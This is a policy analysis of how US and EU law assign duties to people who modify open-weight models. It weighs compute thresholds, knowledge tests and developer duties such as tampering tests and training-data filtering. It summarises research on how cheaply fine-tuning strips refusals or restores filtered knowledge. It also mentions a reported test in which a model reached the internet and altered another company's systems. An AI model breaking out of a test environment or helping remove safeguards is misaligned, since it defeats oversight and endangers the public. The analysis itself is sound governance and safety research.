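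Abdi, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, interviewed 30 people who made apps for Amazon's and Google's voice assistants. Half were hobbyists, almost none of whom had earned anything from their apps. One described working for T-shirts and socks. The developers were legally responsible for handling users' data properly, and all of them understood that they needed a privacy policy, but they avoided writing one. Some copied a policy they found online, and others reused a template or linked to a client's policy. None described worrying about the consequences of an inadequate policy.

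Abdi and colleagues argue that small developers were very unlikely to face enforcement, since data protection authorities were struggling to deal with complaints against even the biggest companies. Amazon and Google checked apps before listing them, but the checks were weak. In earlier research that Abdi and colleagues cite, a team submitted 615 apps that broke the stores' rules. Amazon approved every one it received, and Google approved 39%. Some of the interviewees also designed their apps so that they could change them later without another check.

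The professionals, by contrast, consistently described data as a matter of compliance, and one said that holding personal data "opens me up to too much risk". Legal duties seemed to influence people who had clients and a business to protect, even though inspections were rare. A start-up that modifies models would probably respond similarly.

Developers were as often ignorant of their duties as indifferent to them. Several thought the information they collected wasn't personal enough to count, and many assumed the company hosting their app handled security. Someone who fine-tunes a model could just as easily assume the original developer had handled safety. A larger fine would do little to correct that mistake, but a clear instruction to retest the model after fine-tuning might.

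The comparison has limits. Abdi and colleagues analysed only 27 of the interviews, too few to show how common these attitudes are, and their study is about privacy rather than dangerous outputs. Amazon and Google also knew who their developers were and could reject an app, whereas anyone can publish a model on a hub without prior approval. If anything, deterrence is probably weaker for anonymous modifiers, especially those who remove guardrails on principle.

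### Borders

As written, the American state laws cover developers well outside the states that passed them. RAISE covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, and Crowell & Moring advises that the three laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use. A Chinese laboratory that releases a large enough model is therefore covered. But if the laboratory has no staff, assets or customers in the United States, a state attorney general has little means of collecting a penalty from it.

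Banning a dangerous model instead might not stop copies from circulating. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which American law can reach. Ordinary users and companies would then avoid a banned model, much as they avoid other illegal goods online.

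MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary users, and Peng is probably right about determined ones, who can keep a copy or find one abroad. A ban's usefulness depends on which group causes the harm. It could do a lot against careless businesses and casual makers of sexual deepfakes, but much less against skilled attackers. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies are the real difficulty and proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks, using access to the American market as leverage.

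### The American review of new models

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the cyber capabilities of new AI models before their developers release them, but it reportedly chose not to include open-weight models. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk.

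Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies, but MacCarthy understands it to include Chinese models as well.

The White House has not explained its decision. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. One is that reviewing an open model's safeguards achieves little if anyone can remove them afterwards. The other, which it thinks more important, is competition with China. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had said the administration wanted to build up American open-source AI and have the world adopt it. MacCarthy also credits a lobbying campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

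MacCarthy argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models apply equally to open ones. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt that version from the same tests just because the public will be able to download it. MacCarthy answers the objection that people can remove an open model's guardrails by arguing that they can also remove a closed model's, for example through fine-tuning.

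That reply is weak, because only the owner of a closed model can correct a fault or cut off a customer after release. But the objection has a weakness too. According to Tech Brew, the review tests what a model can do, not how well it refuses, so removing the guardrails doesn't make the results out of date. For an open-weight model, the test is most useful before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The case for the exclusion therefore rests mainly on competition. Delays could discourage American companies from releasing open models and leave the market to Chinese ones that no American agency has reviewed either.

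Including open-weight models would let the government see what Meta or another large company was about to publish, but it would not cover changes others made to the model afterwards.

### The case for concentrating on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for aiming rules at the biggest companies. They propose that AI safety law should apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way.

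One reason is the cost of compliance. The most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, so the companies that build them can afford to write safety plans and hire auditors, while a start-up might not survive the expense. Governments also have few officials who understand the technology, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want those officials to concentrate on the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first.

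They also think that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, although it probably fell below the usual 10^26 threshold. A spending test avoids this problem and would leave out Airbnb, unless Airbnb began spending heavily on AI research. Some risks, such as a company failing to protect its research secrets or to notice a saboteur on its staff, also don't come from any single model.

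Rules for large companies may indirectly help governments prepare for open models. If companies promptly share test results for today's best closed models, governments get a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar hacking abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that existing law already forbids many misuses of AI, such as identity fraud and sharing sexual images of children. But they accept that their approach would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. For dangerous systems outside the largest companies, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on possessing such models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They are more confident about investing in defences for critical infrastructure.

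### What this leaves uncovered

An anonymous hobbyist who publishes a model without guardrails has no enforceable duty under the three state laws. Lowering the revenue threshold would change little, because the hobbyist would still be hard to find and might be unable to pay a fine.

The start-up that accidentally weakens a model's refusals also falls outside these laws. The main obstacle is the size threshold, since the start-up controls its product and a regulator could easily contact it. This gap looks the easiest to close without making the rules harder on hobbyists.

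A university team would rarely meet the compute threshold, and RAISE also exempts academic AI research at accredited New York colleges. The exemption protects useful work, but it applies whether the team keeps its altered weights in the laboratory or posts them for anyone to download.

The rules cover the foreign laboratory only in part. If it uses more than 10^26 operations to train its model, it must provide the short report and incident notices. If it also earns more than $500 million, it must meet the remaining requirements, assuming that a state can enforce any of this abroad. A laboratory that stays under the compute threshold has none of these obligations, even if its model is only months behind the best American ones and helps with cyberattacks on request.

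## Who should count as the regulated party?

A law can attach duties to what somebody does with a model, such as training, modifying or publishing it or building a product on it, rather than sorting developers by revenue. Those duties can increase as the model becomes more capable, reaches more people or starts to earn money. Under this approach, the same person can move in and out of the law's scope.

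A programmer who fine-tunes an open model on medical notes, for example, might have no legal duties while the model stays on their own computer. If they publish the weights, they might have to describe what they changed. If they sell the model to hospitals as a diagnostic tool, they might have to test it first and report accidents, and most of those duties would end if they withdrew the product.

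A definition like this could cover the small start-up that the revenue thresholds in American state laws exclude. But its reach depends heavily on which act triggers the duties and how large a change must be to count. The EU's AI Act has a variable definition that in practice covers almost no modifiers.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a model or product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom it will treat as the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission enforces these duties and will follow its own guidelines.

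The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters, but older models may fall below the threshold even if they are larger. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan and the Chai app, has six billion parameters and would have needed about 2.8 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^23 FLOP, far more than developers generally used in 2021. The Commission allows exceptions for unusually capable models below the threshold and narrow ones above it.

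The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based elsewhere and charge nothing. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the market, and the uploader, not the hub, is the provider. But the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives a model away can still meet that condition, while a hobbyist who earns nothing could argue that a free upload isn't commercial. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment.

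A business can also become a provider without changing a model's weights. If a foreign developer clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, and a start-up builds the model into a product for EU customers, the European Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider.

Providers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

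The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of California's, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a tenth as much training text to cross it, or about 16 trillion tokens. Some of the small models the Commission uses as examples were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Kimi very likely crossed the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, or fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

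### The one-third test for modifiers

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses compute as an indicator of such a change, so the modifier probably counts as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

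Some original developers don't disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Most models took more compute than the threshold for their category, so the substitute is usually stricter than the standard test, and a modifier can become a provider more easily when the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute.

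For a typical language model, the Commission's annex estimates training compute, C, from the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A modifier would become its provider after using a third of that, or about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Now suppose that a start-up fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels:

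6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This is 500,000 times less than the test requires. To reach the threshold by training the whole model, the start-up would need five trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used.

Removing guardrails can take far less compute. Researchers have undone some protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. If 100 examples averaged 500 tokens each, fine-tuning this model on them would take about 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. A modification that involves no further training would use essentially no compute.

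The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data, so a single fixed limit would have been harder on people who modify large models. That is a sensible reason for using a fraction, but it doesn't show that compute is the right thing to measure. Compute measures how much work the modifier did, and very little work can remove a model's refusals.

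Compute is an imperfect guide even to capability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most techniques raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists other ways to reach advanced abilities below a compute threshold, such as giving a model more computing time for each answer.

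The guidelines could be read more strictly. Someone who strips the guardrails from a model with systemic risk arguably changes that risk significantly, however little compute they use. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. Most modifiers will reasonably rely on that answer.

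### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The one-third figure remained after a public consultation in spring 2025. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, the final text clarifies that the test applies only to modifications by someone other than the original developer. A model that the developer fine-tunes itself is legally still the same model.

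The draft also had a second test, which Hacker and Holweg (2025) describe approvingly in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. A modifier would have become a provider if their compute, added to the original developer's, took the model past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The test was meant to stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting the training between them. The final section on modifiers leaves it out. Someone who adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 brings the total above 10^25, but has added only 22% and so stays below the one-third threshold.

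Because the test is in guidelines rather than the Act, the Commission can change it without new legislation. The Commission admits that few modifiers currently meet the test and expects more to do so as they use more compute. Companies that retrain models extensively may do so, but people who remove guardrails won't, because they have no reason to use more compute.

### What the open-source exemption changes

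The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from part of their duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users, a condition Meta's Llama licences have included. A provider may, however, prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, so this standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's.

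The provider also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets payment broadly to include making users buy support, offering the model only on a website that shows them advertisements, and collecting their personal data for anything except the model's security. Optional paid extras are allowed, as are sales between very small businesses. A start-up could therefore keep the exemption if it published its weights for free and sold help with installing them, but not if it only sold access to the model through its own website.

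The exemption removes the duties to keep technical documentation, to prepare information for businesses that build on the model and to appoint an EU representative. The copyright policy and the summary of training data remain compulsory. Even without the exemption, the Act wouldn't require providers of ordinary general-purpose models to test or preserve guardrails. Abolishing it would therefore add paperwork but do little about models whose refusals someone has removed.

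The exemption doesn't apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold, so the provider of an open model has the same duties there as the provider of a closed one. The Commission also won't let a provider avoid this category by citing the model's safeguards, which is especially sensible for open-weight models because their safeguards can be removed.

### Products have a different test

A start-up that fine-tunes a model and sells access to it is usually the provider of an AI system, even if it isn't the provider of the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed definitions in 896 academic papers and over 80 policy and technical documents, and found the boundary between models and systems unclear. It proposes defining the model as its trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that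 handles inputs and outputs.

Under that definition, training away a model's refusals changes the model, but leaving out a filter changes only the system. This difference can decide who is responsible. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court found that parts of the app around the model had led it to produce the material, so the app's developers were at fault and not the model's developer.

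For most systems, the AI Act requires little more than transparency towards users. Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, regardless of how much compute the modification used. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it affects either the system's compliance with the rules or its intended purpose.

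A business can also become a provider by using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job applications. They think this would immediately make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if people made every later decision.

The AI Act therefore already contains a test based on consequences, but it applies only to a limited set of uses. Hacker and Holweg note that a chatbot isn't high-risk even if it mostly produces hate speech. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a company might also avoid the test by steering a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning it to the same effect, then arguing that it hadn't substantially modified the system. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties, and that the accuracy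 requirements will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

### Measuring the change instead of the effort

Hacker and Holweg would extend the consequence-based approach to general-purpose models. They would keep the one-third test but add a "consequence scan", in which the modifier assesses how the changed model could fail and how serious the results would be. A modifier who found a major new risk would become a provider regardless of how much compute the change used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

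Their best argument is that otherwise nobody would have to assess some modified models. If an organisation fine-tuned a powerful model on posts from 4chan, the original developer would not have made the change, and the organisation would fall below the compute threshold, so neither would have to assess the resulting hate bot. GPT-4chan shows that people do make such bots, although its base model was weak.

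The drawback is that modifiers would assess the risks of their own changes. A consequence scan might work well in a company with lawyers and customers. A hobbyist who removes guardrails on principle either won't do one or will conclude that the risk is acceptable. A start-up might do one in good faith and still miss the problem.

In a study for the Commission's research centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change directly. They would test a model before and after modification and compare either its overall abilities or its answers to individual questions. A regulator could also use quicker substitutes, such as the amount of fine-tuning data, once experiments have shown how well they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold, and they argue that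 there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, so where to draw the line is a legal and political choice.

Comparing two models' refusals takes much less work than comparing all their abilities. Sokhansanj used only 50 unsafe requests and found a very large gap in refusals between modified and unmodified models. A test of that size could miss subtle damage, but it would catch the large changes that matter most here, and a start-up could run it in an afternoon.

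### How to choose a criterion

Williams and colleagues offer the most thorough guide to choosing which modifiers a law should cover. They think that a modifier should have duties only if the change has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and if regulating the modifier would reduce that risk. Since no regulator can check this for every model, a law needs criteria that stand in for it. They sort the possible criteria along five dimensions:

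- the modifier, for example how many employees they have
- the modification, for example how much compute it took or whether it altered safety features
- the modified model, for example whether it can do dangerous tasks that the original couldn't
- the original model, for example how much compute its training took
- the original developer, for example whether it can monitor what modifiers do.

A good criterion for deciding whom to regulate should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. No criterion meets all four requirements. The size of the modifier's business is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, but a compute threshold misses changes to safety features that need little compute, and a developer can stop just below it. A test of the modified model's abilities tracks some risks well, but somebody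 has to run it, and they can do so only after the model has been modified.

One comparatively good test for whether a modifier should count as the regulated party is whether they altered the model's safety features. Williams and colleagues consider this a fairly good sign of some risks and fairly easy to measure. They warn that the test could be too strict, since it would also cover trivial alterations, and that people may find other ways to make a model more dangerous.

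Lawmakers also have to choose between specific and general wording. A specific rule might cover anyone who uses more than a stated amount of compute. A general one might cover anyone with reason to believe that their change made the model unacceptably risky. The specific rule is easier to follow but goes out of date as techniques change, while the general rule lasts longer but leaves more people unsure whether it covers them.

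### A test based on what the modifier knows

Williams and colleagues combine the two kinds of wording. Their proposal would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. These people would have duties if they intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if they had other reasons to believe that their change could have created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement at dangerous tasks or the use of a lot of compute.

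These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and describe the model, their changes to it and their plans for it. They would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable, or that they had reduced it, for instance by adding new safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. The original developer could exempt them from these requirements by showing that the model did not pose a significant risk even without its guardrails.

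This fits the hobbyist's conduct much better than the one-third test does. Hobbyists often advertise the change in the model's name, so their knowledge of it would be easy to prove. But few people who publish such models anonymously would register their names with a regulator voluntarily, and anyone who published the weights would struggle to show that they had contained the risk.

The start-up, by contrast, would probably register if it had to, but it doesn't know that its model has changed. The rule would cover it only if it had some reason to suspect a problem. Original developers could supply that reason by stating clearly in the documentation that any fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals. A start-up that ignored the warning could no longer claim ignorance.

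Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and regulate modifiers only if monitoring showed that enough harm still came from modified models. They worry that compliance costs would drive small businesses out, that other modifiers would ignore the rules, and that regulators couldn't supervise so many people. They also see lighter duties on modifiers, such as registration, as a way for regulators to learn who modifies models.

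### Two other designs

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, places "open-source software stewards" between manufacturers and people with no duties. A steward is an organisation that gives ongoing support to the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use and helps keep them viable, but isn't their manufacturer. Foundations that maintain widely used free software are the obvious example.

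Stewards must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain security problems, but regulators can't fine them for breaking these rules. Most of the law applies from December 2027. It was written for software, and it is unclear how far it covers model weights released on their own, so it is mainly useful here as a template for AI legislation.

A steward category could suit a non-profit research group that maintains a family of open models. The group can answer a regulator's emails and publish warnings, but might stop releasing models if it faced multimillion-euro fines. The category wouldn't cover hobbyists, because a steward has to be an organisation. It also wouldn't cover a team that publishes one model and doesn't maintain it.

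California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would instead have assigned responsibility for a modified model based on how much fine-tuning it had received. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. Before release, that developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

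This arrangement would have made someone responsible for every modified version of a covered model, but often that would have been a company that had never heard of the modifier and couldn't withdraw the copy. The EU guidelines also suggest some responsibility for the original provider when a model has systemic risk. The European Commission reasons that the provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the one-third mark, which implies that it should consider smaller ones in its own risk assessment.

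When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which has no separate category for derivative models.

### The definitions applied to the four cases

The hobbyist, the start-up and the university team in the table are each assumed to use very little compute to change a model that the law in question already covers, while the foreign laboratory trains its own model. Hacker and Holweg proposed "compute plus consequences", and Williams and colleagues proposed the "knowledge test".

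| Definition | Hobbyist | Start-up | University team | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third test | Not a provider of the model | Provider of a system only, with few duties unless the use is high-risk | Not a provider of the model | Provider, with safety duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute plus consequences | Provider if the change creates a major risk | Provider if its scan finds a major risk, which it may miss | Provider if the change creates a major risk | Provider, as under the one-third test |
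| Knowledge test | Covered | Covered only if it had reason to suspect a problem | Covered | Not covered, because it is an original developer |
| Software steward | Not covered, because not an organisation | Not a steward, because it sells a product | Covered only if it supports the model over time | A manufacturer if it sells the model, otherwise possibly a steward |
| SB 1047 | No duties as a developer; the original developer keeps some responsibility | Same as the hobbyist | Same as the hobbyist | Developer if above 10^26 operations and $100 million |

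A definition that covers the hobbyist has a drawback. The hobbyist and the university team have both deliberately weakened a model and published the result, so a rule based only on that act would treat them alike. A research exemption could separate them, but it should depend on how the team shares the weights. Giving the weights to other researchers on request would let people check the work without putting an unguarded model on a public hub.

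### Will small developers know whether they are covered?

Flexible definitions can leave small developers unsure of their legal position, as the AI Act already does. The European Commission tells modifiers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. Hacker and Holweg advise organisations that fine-tune a model significantly to assume, as a precaution, that they have become providers. A start-up with no lawyer can't resolve that disagreement. It might spend money on duties it doesn't have, drop the project, or copy somebody else's documents and hope they are adequate, as some of the voice-app developers did with their privacy policies.

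The Commission wanted conditions that were simple to check, and almost anyone can work out that they have used less than a third of the original compute. But that certainty comes from setting the threshold so high that nearly everyone falls below it. A much lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless projects and still miss the people who remove guardrails.

Combining a high compute threshold with a knowledge test works better. Below the threshold, someone who modifies a model would have no duties unless they had knowingly removed or weakened its safeguards. Someone who adapts a model to Welsh or shrinks it to fit on a laptop could be confident that the rule didn't apply to them. The weakness is that a start-up could escape these duties by not testing whether its modified model still refuses harmful requests, because it then wouldn't know that the safeguards had gone.

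A safe harbour, which is a rule that protects anyone who takes certain steps even if something later goes wrong, could correct that. A regulator could publish a short set of tests for modifiers to run before and after fine-tuning. If the model still refused about as often as before, the law would not cover the modifier. The tests could be mandatory for businesses that sell access to a modified model and voluntary for people who share models for free.

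*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* describes a similar arrangement in American medical regulation, in which the Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan for future changes to it. The manufacturer can then retrain the device's software without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the results meet standards set in advance. For general-purpose models, the safe harbour would have to depend on tests after each change. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee beforehand how much a given amount of fine-tuning will alter a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

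Published tests would also be easy to cheat on, since a modifier could train a model to refuse exactly those questions and answer everything else. The regulator could keep some questions secret and use them for spot checks. Cheating is a smaller worry with the start-up, which has nothing to gain from a model that fails in front of its customers. Refusal tests would still miss other dangers, such as a companion chatbot that encourages a desperate user, so products like that would need their own tests.

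## What should the original developer have to do before publishing the weights?

Thousands of people modify open models, many of them anonymously, but only a few organisations can train a capable one. A regulator that can't supervise the modifiers could place duties on the original developers, who are easier to find and can usually afford to comply. Most of those duties would have to apply before release, because a developer can't recall published weights.

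Lawmakers could require an original developer to do any of the following:

- test the model in the state a hostile modifier would leave it in
- make dangerous abilities harder to restore or add by changing the weights
- release the model in stages, so that problems appear while the developer can still withdraw it
- attach licence terms that forbid harmful uses
- tell modifiers how their changes may affect the model's safety.

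The UK AI Security Institute considers two measures especially important: filtering the training data to reduce risk, and auditing with full access to the weights to measure the risk that remains. This is its technical staff's best guess, but other researchers have similar priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) coordinated the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It recommends testing for worst-case misuse before release and calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out".

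### Testing the model without its guardrails

In an ordinary safety test, testers question a model in the form the developer plans to release. This is not enough for an open-weight model, because some people will use a version that no longer refuses. In a tampering test, the developer or an outside auditor takes a copy of the model, removes its refusals, trains it further on dangerous tasks and measures what it can then do. If the altered copy gives serious help with a biological weapon, the developer can still fix the model or keep the weights private.

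OpenAI ran a test like this on its gpt-oss models before releasing them. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported one, so a legal duty to test would change what most developers do, or at least what they publish. Europe might not need a new law for this, because the AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test for dangerous abilities. The Commission could explain in its guidance that this testing includes tampering.

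Testing should cost little for a company that can train a capable model. Designing a good test is harder. According to Casper and colleagues, results vary with the attack's settings and data, and researchers have no standard procedure. Most studies also cover only fine-tuning, although other changes to the weights can weaken a model's safety too.

A developer that tests its own model has a reason to attack it gently, because it can release the model if the attacks fail. Research on tamper resistance suggests this is a real problem. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of defences often describe them as surviving thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step can include several examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to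 justify outside testers.

Even a rigorous test can only show that a model is at least as dangerous as the testers managed to make it, and somebody may find a better method a month after release. A bad result is therefore a strong reason not to publish, but a good result gives less assurance that publishing is safe.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge largely in place. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents from the training data.

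In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering a model's training data holds up when someone later modifies the model to cause harm. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

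They flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a blocklist. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. In the last phase of training, a more lenient version passed the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions to test knowledge of related but fairly harmless biology. Someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model didn't see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge appeared unaffected.

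The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with defences added after training.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a careless modifier might. The filtered models didn't acquire the missing knowledge, but the added defences quickly stopped working. This may be the more important result for a start-up that fine-tunes a model on its customers' documents. The start-up can't accidentally bring out knowledge the model never had, but it can still weaken the model's refusals on other subjects.

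O'Brien and colleagues say that defences added later, like refusal training, leave the knowledge in the weights. Someone modifying a model trained on filtered data has to teach it the subject.

### How much protection does filtering give?

A defence that is ten times as resistant as a weak one may still offer little protection. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, which would probably cost around a hundred dollars to rent for that long. They concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could easily continue for thousands more.

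They expect the training data to be the harder part. Creating the biology questions and documents they used, along with similar material on other subjects, reportedly cost over $200,000, and real weapons data would require rarer expertise. These requirements could stop a hobbyist but are less likely to stop a well-funded group. Once one group has restored the knowledge and published the weights, nobody else needs the data.

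A filtered model can also use information that a user gives it. When the researchers gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. A user could therefore connect such a model to a search engine to supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the search engine could find the passage without the model. But an expert usually searches better than a novice, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested whether a knowledgeable model also searches better than an ignorant one.

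Circuit breaking, one of the added defences, stopped models from using the passages by scrambling their internal processing of harmful material. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

More recent work tries to strengthen filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small models, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Normally, each training step adjusts the weights so that the model predicts a piece of text better. They filtered medical text out of the training data and then, after every 50 normal steps, used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting them.

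An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make the largest model tested, with about a billion parameters, as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, the attacker needed only 0.10 million. The improvement was about twentyfold for this model but only threefold for the smallest. Larger models could benefit even more if the trend continues, but nobody has shown that it does.

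Two million tokens is still only about twenty novels. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this study, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of success, so their results don't contradict each other. But they do show that a regulator shouldn't expect the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* to hold for every model and subject.

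### Harms that filtering doesn't prevent

Filtering appears to work for specialised facts but not for general behaviour, where it works poorly. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with studies in which researchers filtered out toxic or other harmful text. Some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, possibly because a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to insult someone or encourage a desperate user to harm himself, so filtering would probably not have helped the man who used the Chai app.

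Another reason hacking is difficult to filter out is that the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. They also mention that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't tell why filtering works in some cases and fails in others.

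Sexual images of children are the clearest documented harm from modified models. The Singapore Consensus recommends shared filters that keep such images out of training data and describes the science as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are getting developers to adopt common standards and making safeguards that survive later changes. But removing illegal images may not be enough if a model can still generate them by combining what it has learned from legal ones.

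Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Virus genomes are easier to obtain than a custom-made set of weapons documents, so the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hope for may not exist in this field.

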